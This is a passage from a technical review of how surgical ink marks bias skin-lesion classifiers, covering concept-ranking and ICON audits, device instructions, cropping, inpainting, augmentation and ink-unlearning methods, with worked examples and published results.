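The researchers then looked at the images that most strongly activated these two concepts and saw blue and purple pen marks. From the list of words alone, someone might have concluded that the model was detecting tattoos or bleeding. Similarly, a concept labelled "hair" in a slightly larger model responded to pictures of the scalp. The method finds a direction in the activations, but a person has to look at the images to find out what it means.

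From this, the researchers predicted that purple marks would raise the output in three of the four settings but not for light skin with examples. To test it, they used Google's Gemini 3 to generate close-up pictures of light and dark skin without lesions. They drew four purple dots on each picture at random positions and compared the output with and without the dots.

| | No example images in the prompt | Example images in the prompt |
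|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | Dots raise the output for "malignant" | Dots raise the output for "malignant" |
| Light skin | Dots raise the output for "malignant" | Dots no longer have this effect |

The result is more convincing because the dots had no effect in the setting where none was predicted. If the model had responded to any strange object, the dots would probably have raised the output in all four settings. Poor visibility can't explain the exception, because the dots were the same dark purple in every picture and should have stood out more on light skin.

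The paper gives the size of each change only in a chart, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their practical importance. The results are also not a reliable estimate of how many diagnoses ink would change, for three reasons. The pictures contained no lesion, so the model may have taken the dots for lesions. The researchers measured only the output for "malignant", and the output for "benign" could have risen as well. They also made ten altered copies of each picture, which provide less information than ten different pictures. Drawing dots beside real lesions in the DDI photographs and counting how many answers change would give a more useful figure.

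Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example images may have contained different amounts of ink on light and dark skin. Each prompt included only 4 malignant and 12 benign examples, so one or two marked images could have changed the result. Someone could check this by removing the ink from the examples and repeating the test. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that a model's reliance on ink can change with the prompt while its weights stay the same. A clinic that uses such a model should test it with the exact prompt its doctors will use, including any examples.

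OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct is a small open model, so these results don't show how current commercial models respond to ink. Outsiders can't use Visual Concept Ranking to find out, because it needs gradients that the companies don't make available. But anyone who can send pictures to a commercial model can run the paired test from the previous section.

### Separating ink from the diagnosis

The invented example in which the network ignores ink but has a sensitivity of 0.51 illustrates a more general problem. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that concept activation vectors often give false positives because they treat each concept separately. Linear probes, simple formulas that predict from a layer's activations whether a concept is present, have the same problem. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about ink, but the network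 may not use that information. The probe may even be detecting melanoma, if ink and melanoma often appear together in the audit images.

ICON divides the variation in a layer's activations jointly among the diagnosis and all the concepts. Suppose a network's log-odds correlate at 0.8 with the diagnosis and 0.4 with ink, and ink correlates at 0.5 with the diagnosis. On its own, ink accounts for 0.4² = 16% of the variation. But 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.4, so the diagnosis alone can explain the whole correlation between ink and the log-odds. ICON therefore attributes 0.8² = 64% of the variation to the diagnosis and 0% to ink, leaving 36% unexplained.

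When there are many activations and many concepts, ICON first uses partial least squares to find combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it credits the concept with the largest weight first, and then credits each other concept only for what it adds to the concepts before it.

#### Ten networks with a planted artefact

Rane and colleagues removed 795 pictures with a visible microscope lens from the ISIC 2019 images, then inserted an artificial lens artefact into a controlled share of the melanoma pictures. They trained one network without the artefact and nine with it in 10% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, in steps of 10 percentage points.

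To measure how much each of the nine relied on the artefact, they compared its accuracy on test images that contained the artefact at the training rate with its accuracy on the same images without it. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points in the network trained at 10% to 7.0 points in the one trained at 90%. Across the ten networks, the artefact's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43% according to ICON. (This is a share of the variation that ICON could assign to the nine artefacts and nine diagnostic classes, leaving out the unexplained part.)

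The researchers then tested in two ways whether the methods would falsely detect a feature the network had never learned. They audited the clean network with images in which the lens correlated increasingly with melanoma, and the network trained at 40% with images in which a printed timestamp correlated with the lens. No network had seen the timestamp in training.

| Method | Importance given to the lens in the clean network | Importance given to the timestamp |
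|---|---|---|
| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Linear probe | Rises to 12% as the lens goes more closely with melanoma | Rises as the timestamp goes more closely with the lens |
| Concept activation vector from a linear classifier | High and unstable | Between 0.5% and 11% |
| Concept activation vector from the difference of averages | High and unstable | About 9% |

All these figures come from the last two layers. ICON also detected the lens in the early layers of the clean network. This is not a fault, because the lens is in the picture and the first filters respond to it. The clean network's later layers filtered the lens out, but in the network trained at 40% it remained important through to the output. A developer checking for ink should therefore follow it through several layers rather than treat a response to violet in an early layer as evidence of a problem.

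#### How this bears on Visual Concept Ranking

Visual Concept Ranking also estimates a vector for each word separately, so the criticism could apply to it, even though it was right in 92% of the trials with a misleading feature. Janizek and colleagues' benchmark tested whether the method found the right direction for a feature the model had seen in training, whereas Rane and colleagues' benchmark tested whether a method gave a score near zero to an artefact the network had never seen.

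The two methods also score concepts differently. The usual score for concept activation vectors is the share of images in which the directional derivative is positive, so a tiny sensitivity that is positive in every image gets the highest possible score. Visual Concept Ranking averages the derivatives, so small sensitivities get low scores. This may make it less prone to false positives, but neither paper tested that directly.

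#### Using ICON for ink

The planted artefacts were a lens and a timestamp, which vary much less than pen marks in shape, colour and position. ICON also assumes that a feature changes the activations roughly linearly. If a network represents ink nonlinearly, part of ink's influence will end up in the unexplained share. That share also grows if ink is missing from the list of concepts, and ICON can't distinguish the two cases.

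Giving credit to the strongest concept first reduces false positives, but it could also hide a real reliance on ink. If almost all the melanomas in the audit images are marked and almost none of the nevi are, most of the credit that belongs to ink may go to the diagnosis instead. The developer should choose audit images in which ink and diagnosis are only weakly related. When ICON gave the lens 43%, the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the audit images was 0.30.

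In simulations, ICON's accuracy levelled off at about 250 labelled images. If 2.3% of images contain ink, as in the Heidelberg count, a random sample of 250 would include about six with ink, so the developer would have to deliberately add more. In the same simulations, an ordinary regression that included all the concepts was about as accurate as ICON at the final output but much less accurate in earlier layers. A developer who wants to know only whether ink affects the score could start with the regression.

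### Confirming a finding on the image

Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests, and Janizek and colleagues describe their method as a way to generate hypotheses. Saliency maps need the same caution. When any of these methods suggests that a network relies on ink, that remains a hypothesis until someone changes the ink in an image and the output changes as predicted.

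The purple-dot experiment is a good model for this step because the researchers knew in advance where the effect should and should not appear. If ICON or a map suggested that ink affects a convolutional network's output only for irregular lesions, a developer might predict that a violet line will raise the log-odds for nevi with irregular borders but not for nevi with smooth ones. The explanation is wrong if the paired test contradicts either part of that prediction.

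If an internal method and an image test disagree, the image test should take precedence. If a map highlights the ink but the score stays the same when the tester erases the whole mark without touching the lesion, the network does not rely on the ink for that picture. If the score jumps when the tester adds ink, the network has a fault, even if every internal method gave ink a low value.

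## Keeping ink out of the images a classifier sees

A clinic usually can't retrain a classifier that reacts to ink, but it can control the images it gives the classifier. The easiest precaution is to photograph the lesion before anyone marks it, as the Heidelberg team advised after its experiment. If only a marked image exists, the clinic can reject it, crop out the ink or paint over it. Cropping and painting take more work than rejecting the image, and they can alter parts of it that matter for the diagnosis.

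### Photographing before marking

Photographing the lesion before marking the skin adds almost no work when the same person does both. But surgeons also want a picture of the marked site for the medical record, so a clinic needs two pictures, an unmarked one for the classifier and a marked one for the surgeon. It should label them differently so that nobody later submits the marked one to the classifier.

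Doctors who refer patients also need to be told to photograph a lesion before marking it, because their photographs may be the only ones the classifier gets. NHS Lothian's *Image Capture Guidance*, for doctors in Scotland who attach photographs to a dermatology referral, has a step for making sure the skin is clean, dry and free of cosmetics and topical medication, and the instruction about marking belongs there.

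This doesn't help with archived images that already contain ink. It also fails when another doctor marked the patient's skin before the visit. Surgical ink is hard to remove, and partial removal may leave a faint violet tint that is harder to notice than the original line.

Pictures taken just before surgery may also contain ink, because the surgeon may already have drawn on the skin. These pictures are unsuitable for some devices anyway. Hospitals use the British classifier DERM to sort patients with suspicious lesions, but Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) rule out using it on lesions that a doctor has already biopsied.

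Research protocols often leave the order of marking and photographing unclear. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, the device from the Heidelberg experiment, at two skin cancer clinics in Queensland. Doctors photographed lesions that might be melanomas before cutting them out and sending them to a pathologist, but the paper does not mention ink. A doctor could therefore have drawn the incision line before taking the picture and still followed the protocol.

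The omission matters because the device did badly. It raised false alarms for 120 of 259 benign lesions, a specificity of 53.7%, closer to the Heidelberg result with ink (45.8%) than without it (84.1%). But it also missed 42 of 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%. If ink had caused most of the false alarms, it should have raised the scores of marked melanomas too, so the low sensitivity suggests another cause. The lesions may have been hard to classify, since doctors had thought all of them suspicious enough to remove and three-quarters of the melanomas were confined to the top layer of the skin. Ink may have added some false alarms, but the published results don't show how many.

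### Refusing or flagging marked pictures

Two makers tell users to keep ink out of images. Skin Analytics warns that felt-tip marker, stickers or rulers could impair the assessment by its DERM software, even when they don't cover the lesion. A mark at the edge could matter because, according to the manual, DERM first locates the lesion in a dermoscopic image but then uses "contextual information from the entire dermoscopic image" to reach a diagnosis.

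SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026), written for a phone app for the general public, advise against photographing a skin spot that contains foreign matter, such as marker, tattoos, sunscreen or skin cream.

The automatic checks are much narrower than these warnings. DERM checks that a picture shows skin and is the expected type (dermoscopic or clinical), then that it isn't too dark or blurred. These checks wouldn't obviously reject a sharp, well-lit picture of a mole inside a violet circle. SkinVision's app takes the photograph automatically once the picture is "In focus", "Detected" and "Clear". The instructions don't define "Clear", so a user can't tell whether a pen mark would stop the app from taking the photograph.

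Keeping ink out of DERM's pictures therefore depends mostly on the photographer, who may be a healthcare assistant or the patient. A hospital can let DERM's output trigger a referral letter or a discharge without a clinician reviewing it, and then perhaps nobody would notice the ink. When a lesion exceeds the thresholds for several diagnoses, DERM returns the most serious one. If ink pushed the melanoma output over its threshold, DERM would return "possible melanoma" even if a benign diagnosis also scored highly. A paired test could show whether ink does this.

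SkinVision has a partial safeguard. Dermatologists review the pictures that its algorithm rates as risky, so they could catch a false alarm caused by ink. But they would not see a melanoma that the algorithm rated as low risk because the lesion had no ink, unlike the melanomas in the algorithm's training data.

#### What a rejected picture may mean

A later test of a Skin Analytics device shows that a count of rejected pictures can reveal little about why they were rejected. HealthDay (2026) reported on a study of DERM+ that the company's researchers presented at a dermatology meeting in Denver. Of 1,074 lesions photographed with the same phone and lens, 992 had pictures that passed the device's suitability checks. The report doesn't explain why the other 82 (7.6%) did not. If DERM+ has the same checks as DERM, their pictures failed because they were too dark, blurred or the wrong type of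 image, and ink could have contributed only incidentally.

Ink may also have been present in the 992 pictures that passed, because doctors had selected every lesion for biopsy, which is when they tend to mark the skin. The specificity was 24.4%, so the device raised false alarms on about 362 of the 479 benign lesions. Ink isn't needed to explain this figure, since lesions that doctors choose to biopsy are hard to tell from cancer, and a device set to miss very few cancers will raise many false alarms on them. A study that counted the marked pictures among both the accepted and the rejected ones would show how well the screening kept ink out.

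#### Adding an ink check

A hospital or manufacturer could add its own check for ink, for example with a segmentation network like the one Pfau and colleagues trained to label inked pixels. In the earlier example, doctors had marked 98 of a clinic's 980 benign lesions, and the ink caused about 37 extra false alarms. A check that caught 90% of marked pictures and wrongly stopped 5% of unmarked ones would stop about 88 of the marked pictures and reduce the extra false alarms to about 4. It would also stop about 44 unmarked pictures, so a third of the requests for a new photograph would be unnecessary.

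A warning beside the score is less disruptive than a refusal and may be enough when a doctor reads the result. In an automated pathway where nobody would read the warning, the software should refuse the picture. Doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them, so the refused group will contain a higher share of cancers than average, and a refusal must lead to a new photograph or an ordinary examination. Skin Analytics already prescribes assessment by a clinician, remotely or face to face, when DERM is unavailable, and the same arrangement would work for refused pictures.

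#### When researchers keep the marked pictures

Excluding marked pictures from a study is not always necessary. Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021) kept them in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*. Their network had to distinguish invasive melanomas, which have grown into the deeper skin, from in situ melanomas, which are still confined to the top layer. All 1,551 melanomas needed removal, and the researchers did not believe that dermatologists who had decided to remove a lesion would mark the invasive ones more often. They also argued that networks should learn from imperfect pictures because clinics produce them. However, they acknowledged a theoretical risk that thick, suspicious-looking melanomas had been outlined more often.

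Their reasoning is sound if marking was equally common in both groups, but they judged that it was rather than counting. The network's AUC of 0.72 is somewhat reassuring, because the presence of ink alone could produce that figure only if the share of marked pictures differed by 44 percentage points between the groups. A smaller difference could still have inflated the AUC a little. The 300 test pictures are public, so anyone could count the marks. The argument would not apply to a network that has to recognise benign moles, because doctors leave most of those unmarked.

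### Cropping to the lesion

Polesie and colleagues also cropped their pictures to remove rulers and irrelevant background, which must have removed some of the ink. The Heidelberg team tested cropping directly, and on pictures they had cropped by hand, Moleanalyzer-Pro had a specificity of 97.2% and a sensitivity of 100%.

| Pictures | False alarms among 107 nevi | Missed melanomas among 23 |
|---|---|---|
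| Unmarked | 17 | 1 |
| With ink | 58 | 0 |
| Cropped | 3 | 0 |

If ink had been the only problem, cropping should have brought the false alarms back to about 17, but it brought them down to 3. Even if all 17 original false alarms had disappeared and three new ones had appeared, chance would produce such a one-sided change in only about one experiment in 390. So cropping removed or changed something besides the ink. The melanoma results add little evidence, because the classification of only one melanoma could have improved.

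Cropping may have reduced the false alarms by removing something other than ink from the border, such as hair, a dark corner or part of another mole. The larger size of the lesion in the cropped picture may also have mattered. A mole 6 mm across fills 30% of the width of a picture that shows 20 mm of skin, but 67% of a 9 mm crop enlarged to the network's usual input size. Bissoto and colleagues found that lesion size was important in how their networks grouped pictures, so this change could affect a score. But if the Heidelberg device gave larger lesions higher scores, cropping should have raised the scores of the nevi, and the false alarms fell.

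Cropping removes the border and also enlarges the lesion. To tell which change reduces false alarms, a tester could replace the border with plain skin while keeping the lesion at its original size. If false alarms fall as much as they did with cropping, something in the border was causing them. If they fall only when the lesion is also enlarged, magnification contributes to the drop.

Cropping also leaves little skin around a mole when the ink forms a close circle. Suppose a doctor has drawn a circle 2 mm outside the edge of a round mole 6 mm wide. The circle's radius is 5 mm, so the largest square that fits inside it has sides of about 7.1 mm, which leaves only about half a millimetre of skin between the mole and the middle of each side. A larger square would show ink in its corners. Filling those corners with plain skin would be safer than blacking them out, because artificial dark corners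 caused very large errors in the dark-corner experiment.

A clinic should ask the maker of a commercial device before cropping pictures for it. Skin Analytics, for instance, ties DERM's stated accuracy to pictures taken with approved hardware, and a hand-cropped picture may differ from anything the company tested.

#### Why training on whole images can still be better

Jin and Ghassemi trained networks on whole images, the lesion alone, or the background alone, and the whole-image networks performed best. Their experiment changed what the networks could learn from, whereas the Heidelberg team cropped test images for a finished network, which kept whatever it had learned in training. The two results therefore need not conflict, although they seem to.

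Training a network only on lesions leaves out the surrounding skin, which can carry medical information. Polesie and colleagues regretted that their crops left too little of it to judge sun damage or whether there were other pigmented lesions. Dermatologists may unconsciously take both into account. A lesion-only picture may also hide how abruptly the pigment stops at the border.

Artefacts in the background can also improve results on a test set from the same archive, so the advantage of whole images could come from useful skin, shortcuts or both. When Bissoto and colleagues gave every image the same background, the AUC fell by about 0.05. This shows roughly how much the original backgrounds helped on their images, but not how much of that help came from useful skin rather than shortcuts.

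The area around a lesion can improve a network's results on average and still cause errors on particular moles, such as nevi with ink beside them. A developer choosing between the two kinds of training should compare the networks on unmarked pictures from another hospital. If the whole-image network still does better there, the skin around the lesion is probably useful. If not, its lead probably came from artefacts or other habits of the original clinics.

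A filter strong enough to remove ink from the whole picture would also remove information that the networks need. Jin and Ghassemi separated low-frequency features, which are broad areas of colour and shading, from high-frequency features, such as fine lines and edges, and found that the low-frequency features were essential for predicting melanoma. Blurring a picture softens the edges of a pen line but spreads its colour into a wider, fainter tint, which can't be filtered out without losing some of those low-frequency features.

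#### When software chooses the crop

Cropping a hundred thousand pictures by hand is impractical, so developers use segmentation. A network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the lesion, and the program keeps the pixels above a threshold, draws a box around them and adds a margin. Sizikova and colleagues, at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cite several studies in which artefacts made segmentation harder. They note, for example, that dark image corners can be as dark as a nevus and make its border harder to find.

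Ink that touches the lesion could cause similar errors. If the network includes the ink in the lesion, the box grows to enclose it and the crop keeps the ink. If the ink covers part of the border, the network has to estimate where the lesion ends. It could also mistake a closed circle of ink for the outline of a large lesion. Bissoto and colleagues saw something like this in a classifier that responded to oval outlines, whether they came from ink, dark corners, gel bubbles or the borders of large lesions, rather than to ink as such.

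The usual measure of segmentation can hide these errors. The Dice score compares the program's outline *A* with a human's outline *B*:

*Dice* = 2 × (*pixels in both*) / (*pixels in A* + *pixels in B*)

A Dice score of 1 means a perfect match. Suppose the lesion covers 10,000 pixels and the program includes all of them plus 500 pixels of ink. The Dice score is 20,000 / 20,500, or 0.98, which looks excellent even though the program labelled a large piece of ink as lesion. Developers who segment images to remove ink should therefore also report how much ink remains in the finished crops.

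Training on more varied pictures may help. The FDA group's simulator, OASIS, renders artificial skin with artefacts and supplies an exact outline of each lesion. Adding its pictures to real ones could improve segmentation on patients' photographs, especially those with artefacts or dark skin. The simulated artefacts did not include ink, so this shows only that the approach is promising.

Cropping out the ink can still leave a clue. In another example from Bissoto and colleagues, a network grouped together pictures with coloured patches although it could not see the patches, apparently because of their position in the picture. Doctors who move the camera to fit the ink into the frame could leave a similar clue by placing the marked lesions off-centre. Centring the crop on the lesion removes that clue, but it remains if the ink is hidden without changing the frame.

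### Painting over the ink

Inpainting keeps the whole picture and replaces only the inked pixels. The program first has to find them, usually by colour. It converts red, green and blue into hue, an angle on the colour wheel, and saturation, which runs from 0 for gray to 1 for a pure colour. These invented pixels show the difficulty:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
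| Bare skin | 220, 170, 145 | 20° | 0.34 |
| Fresh violet ink | 90, 60, 150 | 260° | 0.60 |
| Faded violet ink | 170, 150, 185 | 274° | 0.19 |
| Blue pen | 40, 70, 150 | 224° | 0.73 |
| Blue-gray pigment in a melanoma | 100, 110, 130 | 220° | 0.23 |

A rule that selects hues from 200° to 300° with a saturation above 0.5 finds the fresh ink and the blue pen but misses the faded ink. Lowering the saturation limit to 0.15 catches the faded ink but also selects the melanoma's pigment. Narrowing the hue range to 250° to 300° excludes the pigment but also misses the blue pen. Starting the range at 222° would sort these five pixels correctly, but the blue pen and the pigment differ in hue by only 4°, so a slight change in lighting could make the program select the pigment.

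A program that removes ink from images may mistake blue-gray areas of a lesion for ink. These areas can be evidence of melanoma, so replacing them with ordinary skin could make a melanoma look benign to the classifier, with no obvious damage to the picture. The simplest protection is to segment the lesion first and prevent the program from painting inside it. This works when the ink is some distance away, but ink that touches the lesion makes the outline unreliable where they meet. If ink covers part of the lesion, anything painted there would be made up, so the picture should be retaken.

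#### Filling the gap

Once the program has selected the ink, it widens the selection by a few pixels, because the edge of a pen line blends into the skin. Then it fills the gap. One simple method sets each missing pixel to the average of its four neighbours:

*u*(*x*, *y*) = ¼ [*u*(*x* − 1, *y*) + *u*(*x* + 1, *y*) + *u*(*x*, *y* − 1) + *u*(*x*, *y* + 1)]

For each of the three colours, the program repeats this over the whole gap until the values stop changing. In a single row, where each pixel has only two neighbours, a gap of five pixels between a value of 200 and a value of 170 would become 195, 190, 185, 180 and 175. The filled area is smooth and lacks the pores and fine lines of real skin.

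The widening step matters because the fill takes its colour from the edge of the gap. If a pale violet rim remains there, the fill spreads violet across the whole repair.

Other methods copy small pieces of skin from elsewhere in the picture, which preserves the texture but may also copy hair or part of the lesion. Sizikova and colleagues review methods for removing hair and note that these work less well when hairs overlap or are close to the skin in colour. Pen marks are usually wider than hairs, so the program has to fill in more skin, but violet ink stands out better than brown hair on most skin.

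#### The traces that remain

A network may still detect where ink has been painted over, even if the repair convinces a person. In the invented archive from the section on training, 30% of the melanomas and 5% of the nevi had ink. If a program paints over every mark, the same lesions will have a strip of unusually smooth skin instead. The odds ratio is still 8.1, so the best weight for "smooth strip" is 2.10, the same as it was for ink. A painted-over circle may be an especially strong clue for a network that responds to oval outlines.

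A developer can look for traces of the repairs by training a separate network to distinguish repaired pictures from pictures that never had ink, with the same mix of diagnoses in both groups. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that this network could not tell the groups apart. If it can, the developer can make similar repairs to randomly chosen unmarked pictures until repairs are equally common on melanomas and nevi.

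#### What painting out does to the scores

The measurements described earlier concern artefacts other than ink. Painting out large dark corners removed at most about half of one network's false alarms, and the result depended on the method.

In the coloured-patch experiment, painting the patches out of the training pictures did not stop patches from affecting the network's output. If ink behaves the same way, cleaning the training pictures will not protect a clinic whose own pictures contain ink. The clinic would have to clean those too, and any mark the program missed would be something the network had not been trained on. This is one reason to train networks on pictures that contain ink, which the next section covers.

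*A Holistic Approach to Multi-Modal Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Buler, Buler and colleagues, 2026) evaluated classifiers on original and inpainted images from ISIC 2018. The best model reached 79.8% accuracy, but that figure alone does not show what the inpainting contributed. The paper's 57,630 yes-or-no artefact labels for the same collection are more useful for this purpose. In these labels, the frequency of artefacts differed significantly between lesion types, and the frequency of any traces left by inpainting would differ in the same way.

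To measure the effect for ink, a tester needs four versions of each lesion:

| Version | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | Baseline |
| Marked | Shows the effect of the ink |
| Marked, then painted over | Shows how much of that effect remains |
| Unmarked, then run through the same program | Shows whether the program damages clean pictures |

The last version is easy to forget, but it is the one that would show whether blue-gray pigment had been erased, so the set should include melanomas with plenty of that pigment.

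#### Paired pictures from a simulator

Software that learns to remove an artefact needs many pairs of pictures with and without it. OASIS makes these pairs by placing a lesion in a virtual piece of skin 20 mm square and rendering the scene with and without the artefact. It also marks which pixels the artefact occupies. Each picture takes about two minutes to make, and the published set has 48,642 pictures with their outlines.

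Sizikova and colleagues used image pairs from the simulator to retrain InstructPix2Pix, a general image editor that follows written instructions, to add or remove a named artefact such as a yellow calibration chart. They also propose using the pairs to compare inpainting methods, since the clean version is the correct result.

OASIS simulates calibration charts, rulers, dark frames, hair and blood vessels. Adding ink would take more work, because a pen line follows the skin's surface, soaks in unevenly and fades. The placement rules would also have to change, since OASIS puts charts and rulers near the edge of the picture, adds them only when the lesion is small and keeps them from covering it. Ink placed by those rules would almost never touch a lesion, so the pictures would contain few examples of the marks that are hardest to remove. To train software to remove those marks, developers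 still need photographs of real lesions taken before and after a doctor draws on the skin.

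## Training a classifier to ignore ink

A developer who controls the training can leave the ink in the images and train the network not to rely on it. The goal is a network that gives a lesion the same score with and without ink and still recognises melanomas as well as before. Some methods change the training images or how much weight each image gets, and others change the loss to penalise reliance on ink. Most of these methods need labels showing which training images contain ink.

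### Counting some images more than others

The cheapest remedy is to multiply each image's loss by a number chosen so that, in the weighted total, ink is equally common on melanomas and nevi:

*multiplier* = (*images with that diagnosis* × *images with that ink status*) / (*all images* × *images in the group*)

The invented archive from the section on training had 1,000 melanomas, 300 of them marked, and 1,000 nevi, 50 of them marked.

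| Group | Images | Number if ink and diagnosis were independent | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked melanoma | 300 | 175 | 0.58 |
| Marked nevus | 50 | 175 | 3.50 |
| Unmarked melanoma | 700 | 825 | 1.18 |
| Unmarked nevus | 950 | 825 | 0.87 |

If every score starts at 0.5, the marked melanomas now contribute −87.5 to the slope for the ink weight and the marked nevi contribute +87.5. The two cancel, so training no longer raises or lowers the ink weight.

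Weighting each of the 50 marked nevi by 3.5 makes them count as 175, but a network can still memorise so few images. Once it scores them correctly, the error *p* − *y* is close to zero for each one, and multiplying it by 3.5 makes little difference. The developer therefore has to limit memorising, for example by stopping the training early or penalising large weights.

The developer should also calculate the multipliers separately for each site. In the earlier example of a screening clinic and a referral hospital, pooling the images hid the link between ink and melanoma, so multipliers based on the pooled table would all be 1 and would change nothing.

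Reweighting only removes a link between ink and diagnosis. Using the Heidelberg team's counts for the ISIC Archive, its multipliers would lie between 0.97 and 1.01, so it would have almost no effect.

### Drawing ink on both classes

Adding ink to training images gives the classifier more examples of ink and makes ink less informative about the diagnosis. If a developer adds ink to a random half of the unmarked images in the invented archive, 65% of the melanomas and 52.5% of the nevi will have ink. The odds ratio between ink and melanoma falls from 8.1 to 1.7, and the best ink weight falls from 2.10 to 0.52. The developer can do this without ink labels by adding marks to a random half of all the images, although some images will then be marked twice. Removing the rest of the link requires ink labels, because the developer has to add ink to a larger share of the unmarked nevi than of the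 unmarked melanomas, or combine the added ink with multipliers.

The calculation assumes that the network can't distinguish added ink from real ink. If it can, added ink is a separate feature, and the best weight for real ink is still 2.10. Adding ink only to nevi would be worse, because added ink would then indicate a benign lesion.

The dark-corner experiment suggests this is a real concern. Marks cut from real photographs, like those in the Katsch tool, should be safer than drawn lines, especially if the developer varies their colour, width and position.

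### Replacing the whole background

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in the augmentation study *CAMEO*, changed everything outside the lesion to train a network whose diagnosis would not depend on skin tone. They tested artificial changes of skin tone and did not measure the effect of ink. The method addressed rulers only because they interfered with one of its steps.

The method starts with an ordinary network trained on HAM10000 and uses its saliency maps to estimate where the lesion is. It keeps those pixels and repaints the rest as artificial skin, in one of six tones from very light to very dark. The final network trains on the original images and the repainted copies, with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. The method needs no labels except the diagnosis.

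When Attia and Mukherjee repainted the backgrounds of the test images, an ordinary network lost an average of 8.2 percentage points of accuracy over five training runs, while a network trained with repainted backgrounds lost 2.1. On the unaltered test images, their main models scored 84.8% and 83.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 real photographs of darker skin, the ordinary network classified 64 correctly and the one trained with repainted backgrounds 66, so the large gain on artificial backgrounds did not clearly carry over to real ones.

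Two of their comparisons are useful for anyone planning to do the same with ink. Random backgrounds that did not imitate skin tones worked as well as realistic ones, with accuracies of 81.6% and 81.0% on the repainted test images. So the benefit came from breaking the link between background and diagnosis, and the exact colours mattered little. An early version that filled the background with one flat colour reached 78.7% on normal images but only 56.4% on repainted ones, and the researchers concluded that the flat colour had become a new shortcut.

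Repainting would remove most ink from the copies, but the marked originals would still be in the training set. With one clean copy of every image in the invented archive, 15% of the melanomas and 2.5% of the nevi would have ink, and the best ink weight would be 1.93, down only slightly from 2.10. The copies would still help, because the network would have to recognise the 300 marked melanomas without ink as well as with it. To remove the link between ink and diagnosis, the developer would have to draw ink on some of the new backgrounds, equally often for both diagnoses, and add extra marks to offset those in the originals.

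Ink could also fall within the part of the picture that the program preserves. Attia and Mukherjee found that their saliency maps highlighted rulers, so they ignored the upper right of every map, where rulers usually appeared in HAM10000. Pen marks have no usual place, so they can't be excluded this way. If the map highlights a violet line next to the lesion, the program may copy the line into every new picture as if it were part of the lesion.

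### Removing ink from the network's features

Unlearning methods leave the images unchanged and add a second output, or head, to the network. The first head predicts the diagnosis from the list of numbers *h*, and the second uses the same list to predict whether the image contains ink. The developer needs an ink label for every training image but doesn't need an outline of the ink.

The ink head learns to predict ink as well as it can. The layers that produce *h* learn to make that prediction fail while keeping the diagnosis accurate:

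*loss for the shared layers* = *diagnosis loss* − μ × *ink loss*

The number μ sets how strongly the training removes ink information. The program removes it by gradient reversal. It calculates the gradients of the ink loss as usual, then multiplies them by a negative number before passing them from the ink head to the shared layers. This changes the shared layers in a direction that makes ink harder to predict.

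A large ink loss doesn't guarantee that the information has gone. If the ink head says "no ink" with great confidence for every marked picture and "ink" for every unmarked one, its loss is enormous, but reversing its answers would give perfect predictions. Another kind of penalty, the confusion loss, avoids this by rewarding uncertainty. If the head gives ink a probability of *q*, then

*confusion loss* = −½ ln *q* − ½ ln(1 − *q*)

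This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when *q* is 0.5. It rises to 1.20 when *q* is 0.9 or 0.1, so a confident answer gets the same penalty whether it is right or wrong.

#### The test on the Heidelberg images

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei compared three ways to train a classifier to ignore ink. "Learning Not to Learn" uses gradient reversal and an extra loss term that discourages confident ink predictions. "Turning a Blind Eye" alternates between training the head that predicts ink and training the shared layers with a confusion loss. The third method combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

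All the networks were trained on the deliberately skewed data described earlier and tested on the original Heidelberg pictures. Each result is an average over six training runs, and accuracy is calculated at a threshold of 0.5.

| Network | AUC, unmarked | AUC, with ink | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, with ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink head | 0.990 | 0.902 | 90.3% | 85.3% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 91.8% | 90.6% |
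| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 92.8% | 83.6% |
| Combined version | 0.998 | 0.949 | 92.7% | 91.5% |

Ink lowered the ordinary network's AUC by 0.088. With Learning Not to Learn, the drop was 0.034, about three-fifths smaller, and results on unmarked pictures were no worse. The combined version did nearly as well by AUC and slightly better by accuracy.

Turning a Blind Eye slightly raised the AUC on marked pictures but was less accurate on them than the ordinary network. Its accuracy varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. Even so, a developer who looked only at the AUC would have counted the method as a success.

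Ink also reduced accuracy much less in the ordinary network than in the Heidelberg device. The device classified 112 of the 130 lesions correctly without ink (86%) and 72 with it (55%). The skewed network's accuracy fell by only five points, although its AUC fell further than the device's. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei therefore reproduced the fall in AUC but not the large increase in false alarms, and their results do not show that an ink head could have prevented that increase. The paper does not report specificity, which would measure the effect on false alarms directly.

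The networks date from 2021, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between networks with and without an ink head is more likely to hold for newer designs, but someone would have to repeat it with real marking patterns, because a training set in which every marked lesion is a melanoma is an extreme case.

#### What unlearning can remove by mistake

When ink is more common in images of melanoma, the features that identify melanoma also help to predict ink. In the invented archive, 86% of marked images show a melanoma, compared with 42% of unmarked ones. An ink head given only a perfect diagnosis would still predict ink with an AUC of 0.72. Pushing that AUC down to 0.5 would make the diagnosis less accurate.

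The developer can prevent this by weighting the ink head's training images, with multipliers like those in the first table, so that marked and unmarked images have the same mix of diagnoses. Recognising melanoma then doesn't help the head detect ink. This weighting is impossible in the skewed data, which has no marked nevi left.

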